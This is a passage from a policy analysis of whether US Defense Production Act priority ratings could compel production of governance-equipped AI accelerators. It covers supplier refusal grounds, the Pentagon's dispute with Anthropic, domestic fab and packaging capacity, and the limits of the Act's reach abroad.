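| Permission to place ratings | Already has it | Needs it from Commerce, unless it sits inside one of the five agencies with standing authority | Needs it from Commerce for this purchase |
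| Main difficulty | Can buy only what its own programme needs | Its purpose may not count as national defense | Has to show that a private purchase serves a public programme |

The Pentagon could most easily place a rated order for these chips, because it makes its own determinations and already rates orders for electronics. But a rated order may not exceed the quantity the programme needs, so the Pentagon would need a military use for every chip in an order for 100,000 accelerators. If it wanted to pass some of them to cloud companies or treaty partners, the programme in the written determination would have to include those transfers.

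A civilian verification agency doesn't exist, and its chances of getting chip orders rated would depend on where Congress or the President put it. The Department of Energy looks attractive because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which use very large computers, and its entry in Schedule I covers atomic energy operations. That entry could probably cover governance-equipped accelerators for those computers. But accelerators for checking an AI treaty have little to do with energy, and the Secretary of Energy's power to make determinations is limited to energy.

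That leaves Homeland Security, which covers every national defense programme that the other two secretaries don't. This role doesn't widen the definition of national defense, so the agency would still have to argue that verification protects critical infrastructure or otherwise belongs to homeland security. An agency inside Commerce would have the same problem, because Commerce can authorise ratings but can't declare a programme to be national defense.

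A private data-center operator would have to ask for authority to use a rating. eCFR's *Requests for priority rating authority*, as the rule stood in August 2026, allows this when a company can't get something on time. The company applies to Commerce on form BIS-999 and must show that the purchase supports an approved programme. If no approved programme exists, it must first request a determination. For critical infrastructure, that request goes to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security.

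An operator that sells computing time to the Pentagon under a rated contract can't automatically pass the rating on to its GPU supplier. A rating extends to parts that go into the delivered product, but the GPUs would stay in the operator's building as its own equipment, so the operator would need separate permission to rate its order for them.

### How long the law will last

Most of the Act's powers, including priorities and allocations, expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews them. The annual defense bill passed in 2018 extended them to 30 September 2025. Congress did not renew them in time, so they lapsed at the start of October, and Congress restored them in November. As of August 2026, they were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

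Congress then briefly extended the DPA again in a stopgap budget, which funds the government while the full-year budget is unfinished. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the stopgap, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, lists an extension of the DPA through the stopgap's end date, 11 December 2026. On 5 December, the DPA had six days left.

Congress could renew the Defense Production Act through the annual defense bill, as it did in 2018, but supporters of other laws are competing for a place in that bill. In early November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities wanted to use the bill to renew a cybersecurity law with the same 11 December deadline.

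A lapse in the Act could stop a priority rating from passing down the supply chain. If an agency placed the example order on Monday 7 December with a DO rating, the designer would have until late December to accept it. By the time the designer ordered wafers, the Act would have expired, and the designer might be unable to rate that order. Section 717 lets people carry out contracts made under the Act before it lapses, which should protect the agreement between the agency and the designer. It is less clear whether the section would let the designer place new rated orders to fill that agreement.

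The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that when a buyer's rating authorisation runs out, contracts the buyer has already placed stay rated, but it must consult the bureau before placing further orders under them. A lapse of the Act itself would be more serious, because the bureau would lose its power under the Act to authorise those further orders. Only the Pentagon could then count on the older Selective Service authority.

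The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of 13 August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The bill would limit when the President can use Title I, the part of the Act that contains priorities and allocations. At present the President only has to judge that a contract is necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Under H.R. 7688 he could use Title I only to address one of three things:

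- a national emergency that the President has declared
- a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law
- a public health emergency determined by the Secretary of Health and Human Services

The statute doesn't currently require findings about scarcity and hardship for an ordinary rated order, although the Congressional Research Service presents them as a condition on all use of Title I. If H.R. 7688 passed, its emergency requirement would therefore be the first such condition on a small chip order.

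Only the first of the three triggers could fit governance-equipped chips, and it might not be very hard to meet. Presidents declare national emergencies readily, and dozens are in force at any time. In August 2023 President Biden declared one over China's progress in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, to restrict American investment there. A president could declare another over the risks of AI and order chips to address them. The declaration would need renewing every year, and Congress could vote to end it. Relying on an emergency declaration would be awkward for a government that wanted to start a verification programme quietly, before any crisis.

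The requirement to connect each rating to a declared emergency would also apply to ordinary weapons contracts, and the Pentagon rates hundreds of thousands of contracts a year. An administration would probably keep a broad emergency in force to cover them all, and might then use it for chips too.

The bill's other provisions matter less here. They would widen the definition of national defense, mainly to emphasise public health, and have the director of the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body, coordinate Title I across the government. Agencies would have to consult the committee on their rating procedures.

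### A rating doesn't supply the money

An agency placing a rated order still needs money it is allowed to spend on chips. Section 102 of the stopgap bars the Pentagon from using stopgap funds to start new programmes, sign multiyear contracts or increase production rates, unless the stopgap provides otherwise. A programme to buy governance-equipped accelerators would almost certainly count as new. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the example order would cost $3 billion, which is too much to go unnoticed in an existing budget line.

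The Pentagon would have a few ways around this. The ban covers only money from the stopgap, so the Pentagon could spend procurement money from earlier years, which usually stays available for three years, although using it for a new programme normally requires the agreement of congressional committees. It could also buy governance-equipped chips as ordinary replacements within a computing programme that Congress had already funded, which might work for a few thousand accelerators. The stopgap also exempts "National Security Systems", which in federal law covers computers used for intelligence, military command and weapons, so chips for those systems might be exempt.

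Section 104 of the stopgap similarly bars civilian agencies from spending its funds on activities that Congress didn't fund in 2026, which would rule out a new verification agency. Neither ban applies to a private data-center operator, because it spends its own money. The operator is therefore the only one of the three buyers that could pay for a large new order immediately, but it also has the weakest claim to a rating.

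The Senate Appropriations Committee describes these bans as standard provisions of a stopgap. If Congress passes another stopgap to meet the December deadline, it could easily extend the power to rate orders while barring the Pentagon from starting a chip programme.

### When a supplier may refuse

Section 700.13 of the regulation starts from a duty to accept every rated order. In the version that CustomsMobile reproduced in May 2025, and which FEMA also publishes, a supplier may refuse in five cases:

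1. The buyer won't or can't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
2. The order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply, or a service it doesn't perform.
3. The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
4. The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This doesn't apply if the buyer is the US government.
5. Filling the order would violate another Commerce order or rule under the Act or related laws.

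Commerce changed some of Part 700 in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, so a company planning to refuse an order should check the current wording.

The third ground could protect a cloud company that designs accelerators only for its own data centers. But if it has sold any of them in the past two years, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold or the same share of its production, whichever is greater. Under the fourth ground, if Google or Amazon obtained special authority to buy governance-equipped accelerators, a supplier might refuse the order because the buyer already makes accelerators.

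The first ground gives a supplier some protection against unusual contract terms. If a foundry asks every customer for a deposit before it reserves capacity, it can ask a government buyer for one too. It couldn't require a deposit only for the rated order, because the regulation forbids terms that the supplier wouldn't impose on a comparable unrated order.

A designer that refuses the order has to give its reasons in writing. If the reasons match a permitted ground, the Bureau of Industry and Security advises the buyer to look for another supplier and to come to the bureau only if there isn't one. Few companies design leading accelerators, so a buyer of governance-equipped chips would run out of alternatives quickly.

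### A designer that sells no such chip

The second ground, that the supplier does not supply the item, is the most likely to defeat an order for governance-equipped chips. Commerce has addressed this ground in its published answers to companies' questions. One company had been buying a raw material for a rated contract when its supplier changed the specifications and no longer wanted to make the old version. The main contractor did not accept the new version, so the company asked whether the government could make the supplier return to the old specifications.

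The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it "cannot compel a company to produce an item that it does not supply". It declined to decide whether the two versions were different items, because it would need details of the supplier's inputs and manufacturing procedures.

That supplier had made the requested version until the year before, and Commerce still wouldn't promise to compel it. A government asking Nvidia for security blocks that no company has ever made has a weaker case. The reference to inputs and manufacturing procedures helps the government's case, though, because an accelerator with security blocks would use the same process and machines as the current model and the same kind of wafers, and more than 99% of its transistors could be the same. The designer would reply that a chip *is* its layout. Changing the layout requires new masks (the patterned plates that print circuits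 onto the wafer) and months of testing, and the new chip does something the old one doesn't. The designer's argument seems stronger, since customers buy chips for what they do.

Whether a supplier could refuse depends on how much the governance feature would change what it already sells. If a chip designer already offers firmware that reports a chip's location, an agency can order accelerators with that firmware, and the designer can't claim that it doesn't supply them. If the agency wants new firmware rules on an existing chip, the designer would have to write them and sign them with its secret key. The designer could argue that this is a new item or a service it doesn't perform, but that would be hard for a company that regularly writes custom firmware for large customers.

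A separate guarantee processor avoids most of the problem because, unlike on-die logic, it doesn't have to go through the accelerator's designer. The agency could order standard accelerators from Nvidia, guarantee processors from a company willing to design them, and assembly from a contract manufacturer. Each supplier would be doing something it already does, and Nvidia could refuse only if the plan required it to alter its chip or reveal how to connect to it.

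An agency might try to order standard accelerators under a rating and then amend the order to add governance logic. New masks would surely disrupt the supplier's schedule enough to make the amended order a new one, which the supplier could refuse. A small firmware change might not disrupt it that much.

**Ordering design work as a service.** The definitions in the 2024 rule help the government more than the refusal rule does, because "services" include any effort needed for the development of an industrial resource. That puts engineering work within the reach of the Act. Some companies already sell this service. Broadcom, for instance, helps Google turn its accelerator designs into finished chips. A company like that would find it hard to refuse a rated contract for custom chip design by claiming that it doesn't perform the service. A supplier also may not discriminate among customers, so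 a designer that made special versions of its chips for cloud companies would have to justify refusing to make one for the government.

Even a rated contract for design work wouldn't guarantee a good design. The government can make a company put its order first, but it can't easily tell whether the company has assigned its best engineers. Half-hearted work is especially risky for security features, since one flaw can defeat them.

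Commerce may be able to override a refusal. The list of permitted refusals begins with "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Read literally, this would let the department direct a designer to accept an order for a chip it has never sold. The Act also lets the President require acceptance by anyone he finds capable of performing the contract, and Nvidia is capable of adding 400 million transistors to a die.

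Commerce, however, has said that it can't compel such production "under the DPAS regulation". That statement is guidance, and the department could withdraw it. A designer would then cite the old guidance in court and argue that "capable of their performance" refers to orders in a company's existing line of business. Otherwise, the designer would say, the President could order a carmaker to develop a fighter jet as long as he thought it could. The government would point out that it needs new products most in the emergencies for which Congress wrote the Act. The statute's words favour the government, but Commerce's guidance would make a direct order to Nvidia a risky first test.

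### A foundry that makes whatever it receives

A foundry would have much more trouble refusing, because it sells a manufacturing service rather than a catalogue of finished chips. Every customer brings a different layout, so making one with security blocks is ordinary business. The foundry couldn't refuse merely because it had never made that chip.

A foundry could still refuse an order that fell outside the service it offers. Each manufacturing process has detailed rules on what a layout may contain, and the foundry offers a fixed set of special components for each process. If a tamper-proof design needed a kind of permanent memory that the foundry doesn't offer on its leading node, the foundry could refuse because it doesn't perform that service. Designers of governance features could avoid this by using only components the foundry already offers. The same reasoning applies to packaging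 plants, which assemble chips to order, but HBM makers would be selling their normal product.

The foundry also needs a finished layout from someone with the right to use it. An agency couldn't add a few blocks to Nvidia's layout and send it to a foundry, because the agency doesn't own the layout and probably doesn't have a copy. If Nvidia lawfully refused the design work, the foundry would have no layout to manufacture from, so a rating on the foundry's order wouldn't speed up production.

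This makes ratings most useful to a willing designer that can't get manufacturing slots. A smaller chip company might add security blocks in return for a large government contract. It would have no grounds to refuse the order, and the foundry would have only weak ones. However, the company's accelerators would probably be less powerful than Nvidia's, and fewer data centers would want them.

### The threat against Anthropic

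The government has come closest to testing these questions in a dispute over software. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wouldn't agree and insisted on prohibiting two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

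On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials at the meeting said they might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and might invoke the DPA to use its software whether or not it agreed. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

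A DPA order could have demanded either of two things, and the law treats them differently. The Pentagon could have asked for the existing Claude without the contractual limits on its use. Anthropic clearly supplied that item, so it would have had to use the first ground for refusal and argue that its usage limits were among its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could have replied that "terms of sale or payment" means things like price and delivery, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to defeat a defense order by banning defense uses in its standard contract. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, which makes it harder to call those terms fixed.

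The Pentagon could instead have demanded a Claude retrained to stop refusing certain requests. Anthropic could have said that it didn't supply such a model. The government's best answer would have been that Anthropic adjusts its models all the time, so one more adjustment produces the same item with different settings. Commerce's test of inputs and manufacturing procedures doesn't settle whether it is the same item, because further training starts from the same model but uses new data to change its behaviour. Anthropic could also have argued that forcing a company to change what its model will write is unconstitutional compelled speech.

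No court had to choose between these arguments, because the Pentagon carried out its other threat. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's actions in two courts. A federal district judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled for the company in August. MeriTalk reported that Lin saw the government's conduct as contradictory, because Hegseth had proposed using the DPA to compel Anthropic only days before labelling it a risk.

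The Pentagon continued to treat Anthropic as a risk despite a court ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny reports that the court voted 2 to 1 and that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. These cases concerned procurement and retaliation, so they left open whether the DPA can compel a supplier to make an altered product.

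A chip designer would have a weaker free speech argument than Anthropic, since a circuit that stops a chip when its licence runs out expresses very little. But it could more easily show that the government wanted a new item, because a new die needs new masks and a new production run. The threat the Pentagon did carry out would also be much less useful against a company like Nvidia. The Pentagon could replace Claude with a competitor's model, but if it barred Nvidia's chips from its systems, it would lose the accelerators it was trying to buy.

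## Which steps of production in the United States could be ordered directly?

As of late 2026, a rated order would bind the US plants that make processor wafers for a current Nvidia accelerator and those that build finished accelerators into servers. Between those two steps, the wafers go to Taiwan, where TSMC packages the processors with memory that also comes mostly from Asia. Companies are building US plants for the steps in between, but most of these won't produce anything before 2028.

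### Why foreign ownership doesn't matter

Taiwanese and South Korean companies own several of the most important American plants, but a rating binds these plants just as it binds American-owned ones. The Defense Production Act places its duties on any "person", which it defines to include corporations, with no exception for foreign shareholders, and none of the regulation's five grounds for refusing an order mentions ownership. The Pentagon already relies on this power over foreign-owned companies. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of a British company, builds armoured vehicles for the US Army, and the Pentagon rates nearly all such contracts.

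TSMC runs its Arizona plants through a US subsidiary, and American courts have jurisdiction over the subsidiary's buildings, machines and managers. Large customers negotiate with TSMC as a whole, and the company then decides which plants make which wafers. But if the designer sent a rated order to the parent in Taiwan, it would first have to settle whether US law applies there. It could avoid that question by ordering from the subsidiary and specifying that the wafers be made in Arizona.

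TSMC would seem to have a weak case if it objected that the subsidiary works only for its parent and doesn't sell wafers to outsiders. The subsidiary performs the service the designer wants, and a company could otherwise escape the Act by routing its sales through an office abroad. TSMC's better argument is the practical one that the Arizona plant relies on engineers and process knowledge from Taiwan that no American order can command.

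### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has announced a very large campus in Phoenix, but only one of its buildings makes chips. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the status of most of the buildings as of 5 December. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the equipment date for the third fab (chip factory), and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* gives the processes for the fourth and fifth.

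| Building | Process | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3nm | Structure complete; volume production targeted for the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2nm and A16 (1.6nm class) | Equipment due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2nm class | Early construction |
| Fifth fab | A14 (1.4nm class) or a related process | TSMC broke ground on 4 December |
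| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction; no public production date |

The first fab's process is a generation behind the leading nodes, 3nm and 2nm, but it can make accelerators. In July 2026 TSMC made some of the first of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs there, according to Saleem (2026), *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. The fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *tsmc announces additional 100 billion investment in arizona*. An agency could therefore order a governance-equipped GB300-class chip from Arizona today, but it couldn't order one based on Nvidia's newer Rubin design, which needs the 3nm process, until the second fab opens.

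TSMC doesn't publish the first fab's output. The Wikipedia article *TSMC Arizona* puts it at 10,000 wafers a month in early 2025, with a plan to reach 30,000. TSMC says only that the whole campus will produce "tens of thousands" a month. Apple's purchases allow a rough check, since the company expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. If those chips averaged 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor, about 640 would fit on a wafer, and Apple alone would need at least 13,000 wafers a month. If they averaged half that size, because many go into watches, it would need about 6,300. Nvidia and AMD also use the fab, so its output has probably passed 10,000 wafers a month, though it's hard to say by how much.

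| Order, delivered over six months | Wafers a month | Share of 10,000 | Share of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators, 90% of dies usable | 620 | 6% | 2% |
| 100,000 accelerators, 70% usable (the example) | 800 | 8% | 3% |
| 100,000 accelerators, 50% usable | 1,100 | 11% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 accelerators, 70% usable | 7,900 | 79% | 26% |

The example order would fit easily in one American fab. The fab might even manage an order ten times larger, although at the lower estimate of output this would push out most of its other customers. Of all the parts of the chain, a rating would therefore work best for wafers for a GB300-class chip. The plant exists and runs the right process, and the law plainly applies to it.

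A rating would be much less useful at fabs that are still unfinished. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (March 2026) relayed Taiwanese press reports that customers had booked all the capacity of four US fabs, three of which weren't yet making chips. A rated order would take priority over those bookings once production starts, but until then the three fabs have no wafers to supply. Once the equipment is installed, a plant can take up to a year to qualify its lines and raise output, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*, and advanced chips can take longer because they involve more than 1,000 steps.

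The Act also can't address most of the usual causes of delay in building fabs. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes late federal money, environmental reviews, weak customer demand and a shortage of skilled workers. A shortage of electricians and equipment installers delayed TSMC's first fab, and a rating couldn't have supplied them because the Act exempts employment contracts. Special permission to rate orders for a new fab's machines would help only where late deliveries were causing the delay.

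Taiwan also restricts which processes TSMC may take abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC can legally make its improved 2nm and A16 chips in the United States only once its A14 process is in production in Taiwan, by late 2028. An American priority rating wouldn't change that date.

In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, which now total $265 billion. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the money would probably pay for at least four more plants, counting both fabs and packaging. He gave no schedule, saying it would depend on the market. Once TSMC has built all its announced fabs, Arizona should have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2nm and beyond, according to the City of Phoenix. A priority rating could then cover much more production, but probably not before the 2030s.

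### Intel, Samsung and older American fabs

Intel is the only American-owned company with a leading-edge logic process. In 2025 it began making chips on that process, 18A, in Chandler, Arizona, mainly for its own PC and server processors. It doesn't publish how many wafers it makes. Because it also makes chips for outside customers, Intel, like any foundry, would have little basis for refusing a rated order for 18A wafers. A second site, in Ohio, has been delayed from 2026 to 2030, and Intel said in 2025 that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers.

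The US government negotiated a 9.9% stake in Intel in August 2025, in return for $8.9 billion of funding. The stake gives the government influence over Intel, but it would still need a contract or a priority rating to get a place in the company's production queue. Intel already works for the Pentagon, which might buy governance-equipped chips. Part of the $8.9 billion comes from Secure Enclave, a Pentagon programme meant to secure a supply of advanced chips for national security.

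Samsung has made chips in Austin, Texas, for decades, but only on 14nm and older processes. Its new plant in nearby Taylor was supposed to open in 2024, but Samsung delayed it to 2025 and then to 2026, and switched it to its 2nm process. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Taylor. A new plant on a new process usually spends its first months raising the share of usable dies, so Taylor would be a poor choice for an order with a six-month deadline.

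The older fabs are useful because a companion processor, the separate chip in the FlexHEG proposal, doesn't need to match the accelerator's speed at arithmetic. Its most demanding task is to inspect and encrypt traffic at the speed of the accelerator's links. A designer could plausibly make a version for a plug-in card on a 12nm or 14nm process, which Samsung runs in Austin and GlobalFoundries runs in Malta, New York. A rated order would bind both companies today and would use none of the scarce 4nm wafers.

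### Why a design can't simply move to another foundry

If TSMC's Arizona fab were full of other rated work, sending the same layout to Intel in Chandler wouldn't work, however high the order's rating. A layout is a set of shapes drawn for one foundry's process, and another foundry can't make a working chip from it.

Before a designer starts on a layout, the foundry supplies a kit that describes its transistors, the spacing it allows between wires, and ready-made blocks for common functions such as small memories. The designer first writes the chip's logic as code, which is largely independent of the foundry. Software then turns the code into millions of the foundry's own blocks, places them on the die and routes the wires between them. To change foundry, the designer can keep most of the code but must do nearly everything after it again:

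1. Rebuild the logic from the new foundry's blocks, then place and wire them.
2. Replace the circuits that talk to HBM and to other chips, which engineers tune by hand for one process and often license from specialist firms.
3. Check timing, heat and power use from the beginning.
4. Pay for new masks, make test chips, fix the faults and qualify the product.

TSMC's 4nm process and Intel's 18A are especially different, and a layout made for one has its wires in the wrong places for the other. TSMC's process uses fin-shaped transistors and brings in power from the front of the die, alongside the signal wires. In 18A, the gate wraps all the way around each transistor's channel, and power comes in from the back.

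In 2015, Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9 processor for the iPhone 6s. The two versions did the same job but had separate layouts, and TSMC's was about 9% larger. Apple could use both foundries because it had paid for both designs in advance. Even within one foundry, a designer can't assume that a layout will carry over to the next process. TSMC presents its planned A13 process's compatibility with the design rules of its A14 process as an advantage for customers.

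Governance features add some work. Petrie's security blocks each need a source of random numbers, and other designs store secret keys in microscopic fuses. These parts depend on the physical details of a manufacturing process, so engineers would have to redo them for a new one and test them against attack again. A flaw in the new version could make the chip easier to break into without affecting its computing performance.

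A rating could put the redesign ahead of other work at a firm that sells design services, and the resulting wafers ahead of Intel's other orders, but the engineering in between would still have to be done. The best time to choose Intel is therefore before anyone draws the layout. An on-die governance feature requires new masks anyway, so a government that wanted a second American source could pay for an Intel version from the start. Moving production between two TSMC plants that run the same process is much easier because the layout stays the same. The customer still has to qualify its product on the new line, as AMD has already done for its fifth-generation EPYC server processors at TSMC's Phoenix plant.

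### Where the chain leaves the country

The GB300 processors that TSMC makes in Arizona still go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, as Saleem reported in July. The flight takes less than a day, but a US priority rating has no legal force at the packaging plant, and other customers have already taken the plant's capacity.

TSMC had started the early stages of construction on its first Arizona packaging plant by April 2026, a spokesperson confirmed in the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor, which is further along, expects to finish its plant in Peoria, near Phoenix, in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. In June, TSMC signed a 10-year agreement with Amkor (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S.*, 2026), under which TSMC will buy packaging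 and testing from Amkor (Evertiq, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026).

In September, Amkor announced that customers had already committed to more than the 33,000 square metres of cleanroom planned for the first phase. A later phase will add 60,000 square metres, but its construction won't start until late 2027 and is expected to end in 2029. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will prepay Amkor $1.5 billion to expand in the United States.

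A prepayment wouldn't protect Nvidia's unrated work from a rated order. From 2028, Amkor's Peoria plant could therefore be the most valuable place in the country to use a rating, because the scarcest production step would then be subject to American law. Nvidia might have a good claim to recover some of its money, depending on its contract with Amkor.

Until then, the main domestic alternative is Intel, which does advanced packaging for outside customers in Rio Rancho, New Mexico. One of its methods connects neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges inside the substrate, whereas CoWoS puts a layer of wiring underneath all of them. Intel can package dies from other foundries, so the agency could keep using TSMC's Arizona wafers. The designer would have to adapt the package to Intel's method and qualify it again. This would take less engineering work than moving the processor to 18A, but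 it would still be necessary even with a priority rating.

**Memory.** Even a package assembled in New Mexico would need imported HBM. An accelerator like the GB300 uses eight HBM stacks, so the example order would need about 800,000. Micron, the only American HBM maker, produces its HBM memory dies in Taiwan and Japan. Its plant in Manassas, Virginia, makes other kinds of memory. Micron plans to get the first wafers from a new fab in Boise, Idaho, in 2027, but it has delayed its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030. SK Hynix plans to stack and package HBM in Indiana from 2028, presumably using dies imported from South Korea.

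The rule that a company must use its own stock when it can't buy a part in time helps little here. Memory for Nvidia's accelerators mostly goes straight to the packaging lines in Taiwan, so American warehouses are unlikely to hold many spare stacks.

**Substrates.** Each package also sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the server's main board. Companies such as Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan make the large ones that accelerators need, mostly with an insulating film from one Japanese supplier, Ajinomoto. The United States has almost no volume production. Absolics, a South Korean-owned company in Georgia, received a $75 million CHIPS Act award and is developing glass substrates, which would need a new package design.

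Some AI chips avoid most of these imports. The first chip from the American company Groq kept its working data in memory on the processor die, so it needed neither HBM nor CoWoS, and GlobalFoundries made it on a 14nm process. But Groq built it to run models rather than train them. Most proposals for governance-equipped chips target large training runs, and a chip with so little memory is poorly suited to those.

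### The example order's route

Suppose the agency places its DO-rated order with Nvidia for 100,000 governance-equipped accelerators based on the GB300. Nvidia has finished the layout for TSMC's 4nm process, and it passes the rating to TSMC's subsidiary in Phoenix. The subsidiary reschedules 800 wafers of unrated work a month, if it has to, and ships the government's wafers on time. But the rating doesn't bind TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan, the Korean memory makers or the substrate suppliers, which can all treat their share of the order as ordinary work.

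If the Taiwanese packaging lines accept only half of the wafers each month, 2,400 of the 4,800 will still be waiting after six months, enough for about 50,000 accelerators. Those wafers would have displaced Apple's or AMD's production without giving the government any more chips. The rule against ordering goods sooner than needed would also make it hard for Nvidia to justify an urgent date for wafers that no packaging line is ready to take. Nvidia would need to secure the packaging first, perhaps from its own existing share, and then set the wafer dates to match.

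The finished accelerators could return to the United States for the last step, assembly into servers. Foxconn has a plant for GB300 servers in Houston, and Wistron has a server assembly line in Dallas. Although both companies are Taiwanese, a rating would bind these plants because they are in the United States. It would be of little use unless the accelerators had already arrived.

| Step | US capacity in December 2026 | Company a rating would bind | Remaining foreign dependence |
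|---|---|---|---|
| 4nm processor wafers | TSMC's first Arizona fab, probably 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month | TSMC's US subsidiary | Dutch lithography machines; engineering support from Taiwan |
| More advanced processor wafers | Intel's 18A in Arizona; TSMC's 3nm targeted for the second half of 2027; Samsung's Taylor plant still new | Intel now; TSMC and Samsung as their plants start up | Dutch lithography machines; a TSMC design needs a new layout for Intel or Samsung |
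| Companion processor on an older process | GlobalFoundries in New York; Samsung in Austin | Either company | Ordinary packaging, mostly in Asia |
| HBM | No volume production; Micron and SK Hynix are planning or building plants | Micron and SK Hynix, once those plants open | Practically all stacks come from Asia |
| Substrates | Almost none; Absolics is developing glass versions | Absolics | Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers |
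| Advanced packaging | Intel in New Mexico; Amkor from early 2028; TSMC's plant has no public date | Intel now; Amkor and TSMC later | CoWoS in Taiwan, unless the designer adapts the package for Intel |
| Server assembly | Foxconn in Houston; Wistron in Dallas | Either company's US business | Finished accelerators and many other parts come from Asia |

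## Do the powers reach TSMC's plants in Taiwan and other foreign suppliers?

A priority rating has no legal force at the Taiwanese plants that package Nvidia's accelerators, or at the Korean factories that make most of the accelerators' memory. TSMC holds more than 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan’s Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* (2025). As of December 2026, its 3nm and 2nm wafers still come from Taiwan. The Pentagon has agreements with many allied governments that help American defense orders get filled first, but it has no such agreement with Taiwan.

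### What the rules require when a supplier is abroad

Title I of the Defense Production Act has no clause about conduct in other countries, but the regulation does. In eCFR's 2016 text, section 700.92 limits the rules to "transactions in any state, territory, or possession of the United States" and the District of Columbia. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not change that section in its 2024 rule, which repeats that ratings "have no legal authority outside of the United States". The bureau considers only where a plant is, so even an American company's plant in Japan need not follow the rules.

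The regulation also covers deliveries between branches of the same company, so TSMC's Arizona subsidiary couldn't refuse a rated order on the grounds that it had promised all its wafers to its parent.

Suppose the designer in the example order needs CoWoS packaging in Taiwan. It can't place a rated order there, so it would have to ask TSMC for a packaging date and offer the agency the earliest delivery that date allows. If TSMC has no packaging slot for ten months, the agency will wait at least ten months, even with a DX rating. If TSMC then runs late, the designer must tell the agency immediately, give the reasons and propose a new date.

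TSMC could still choose to put the rated order first. When a company asked about doing this at its own foreign subsidiary, the Bureau of Industry and Security called it "a business decision" and warned that the Act's protection against claims wouldn't apply. That protection means a plant in the United States isn't liable for damages if it delays a customer because it had to fill a rated order. The bureau said the protection doesn't apply abroad because the regulation has no authority there, and the same reasoning covers TSMC's plants in Taiwan. If TSMC voluntarily delayed AMD's packaging to fill the order, AMD could claim whatever its contract allowed.

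A foreign supplier that needs American goods to fill its part of a rated order can ask for permission to place a rated order for them, according to training slides from the Bureau of Industry and Security. TSMC's plants use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. If a broken machine in Taiwan were holding up the government's accelerators, TSMC could request a rating for its spare-part order through the official managing the accelerator contract. Suppliers in any foreign country can do this, even if the country has no supply agreement with the Pentagon. A rating might save a few weeks after a breakdown, but it wouldn't create a packaging slot.

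### How courts decide whether a law applies abroad

The government could change its regulation. Section 700.92 already allows official actions that specifically state a wider reach, so Commerce could try issuing a directive to a plant in Taiwan. But a directive can't exceed the Act's scope, which courts decide.

Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, "federal laws will be construed to have only domestic application" unless Congress clearly intended otherwise (Supreme Court, *RJR Nabisco v. European Community*, quoted in Hawkins 2016). Courts presume this because Congress usually has domestic problems in mind when it writes a law, and because applying American law to conduct in other countries can cause diplomatic conflict.

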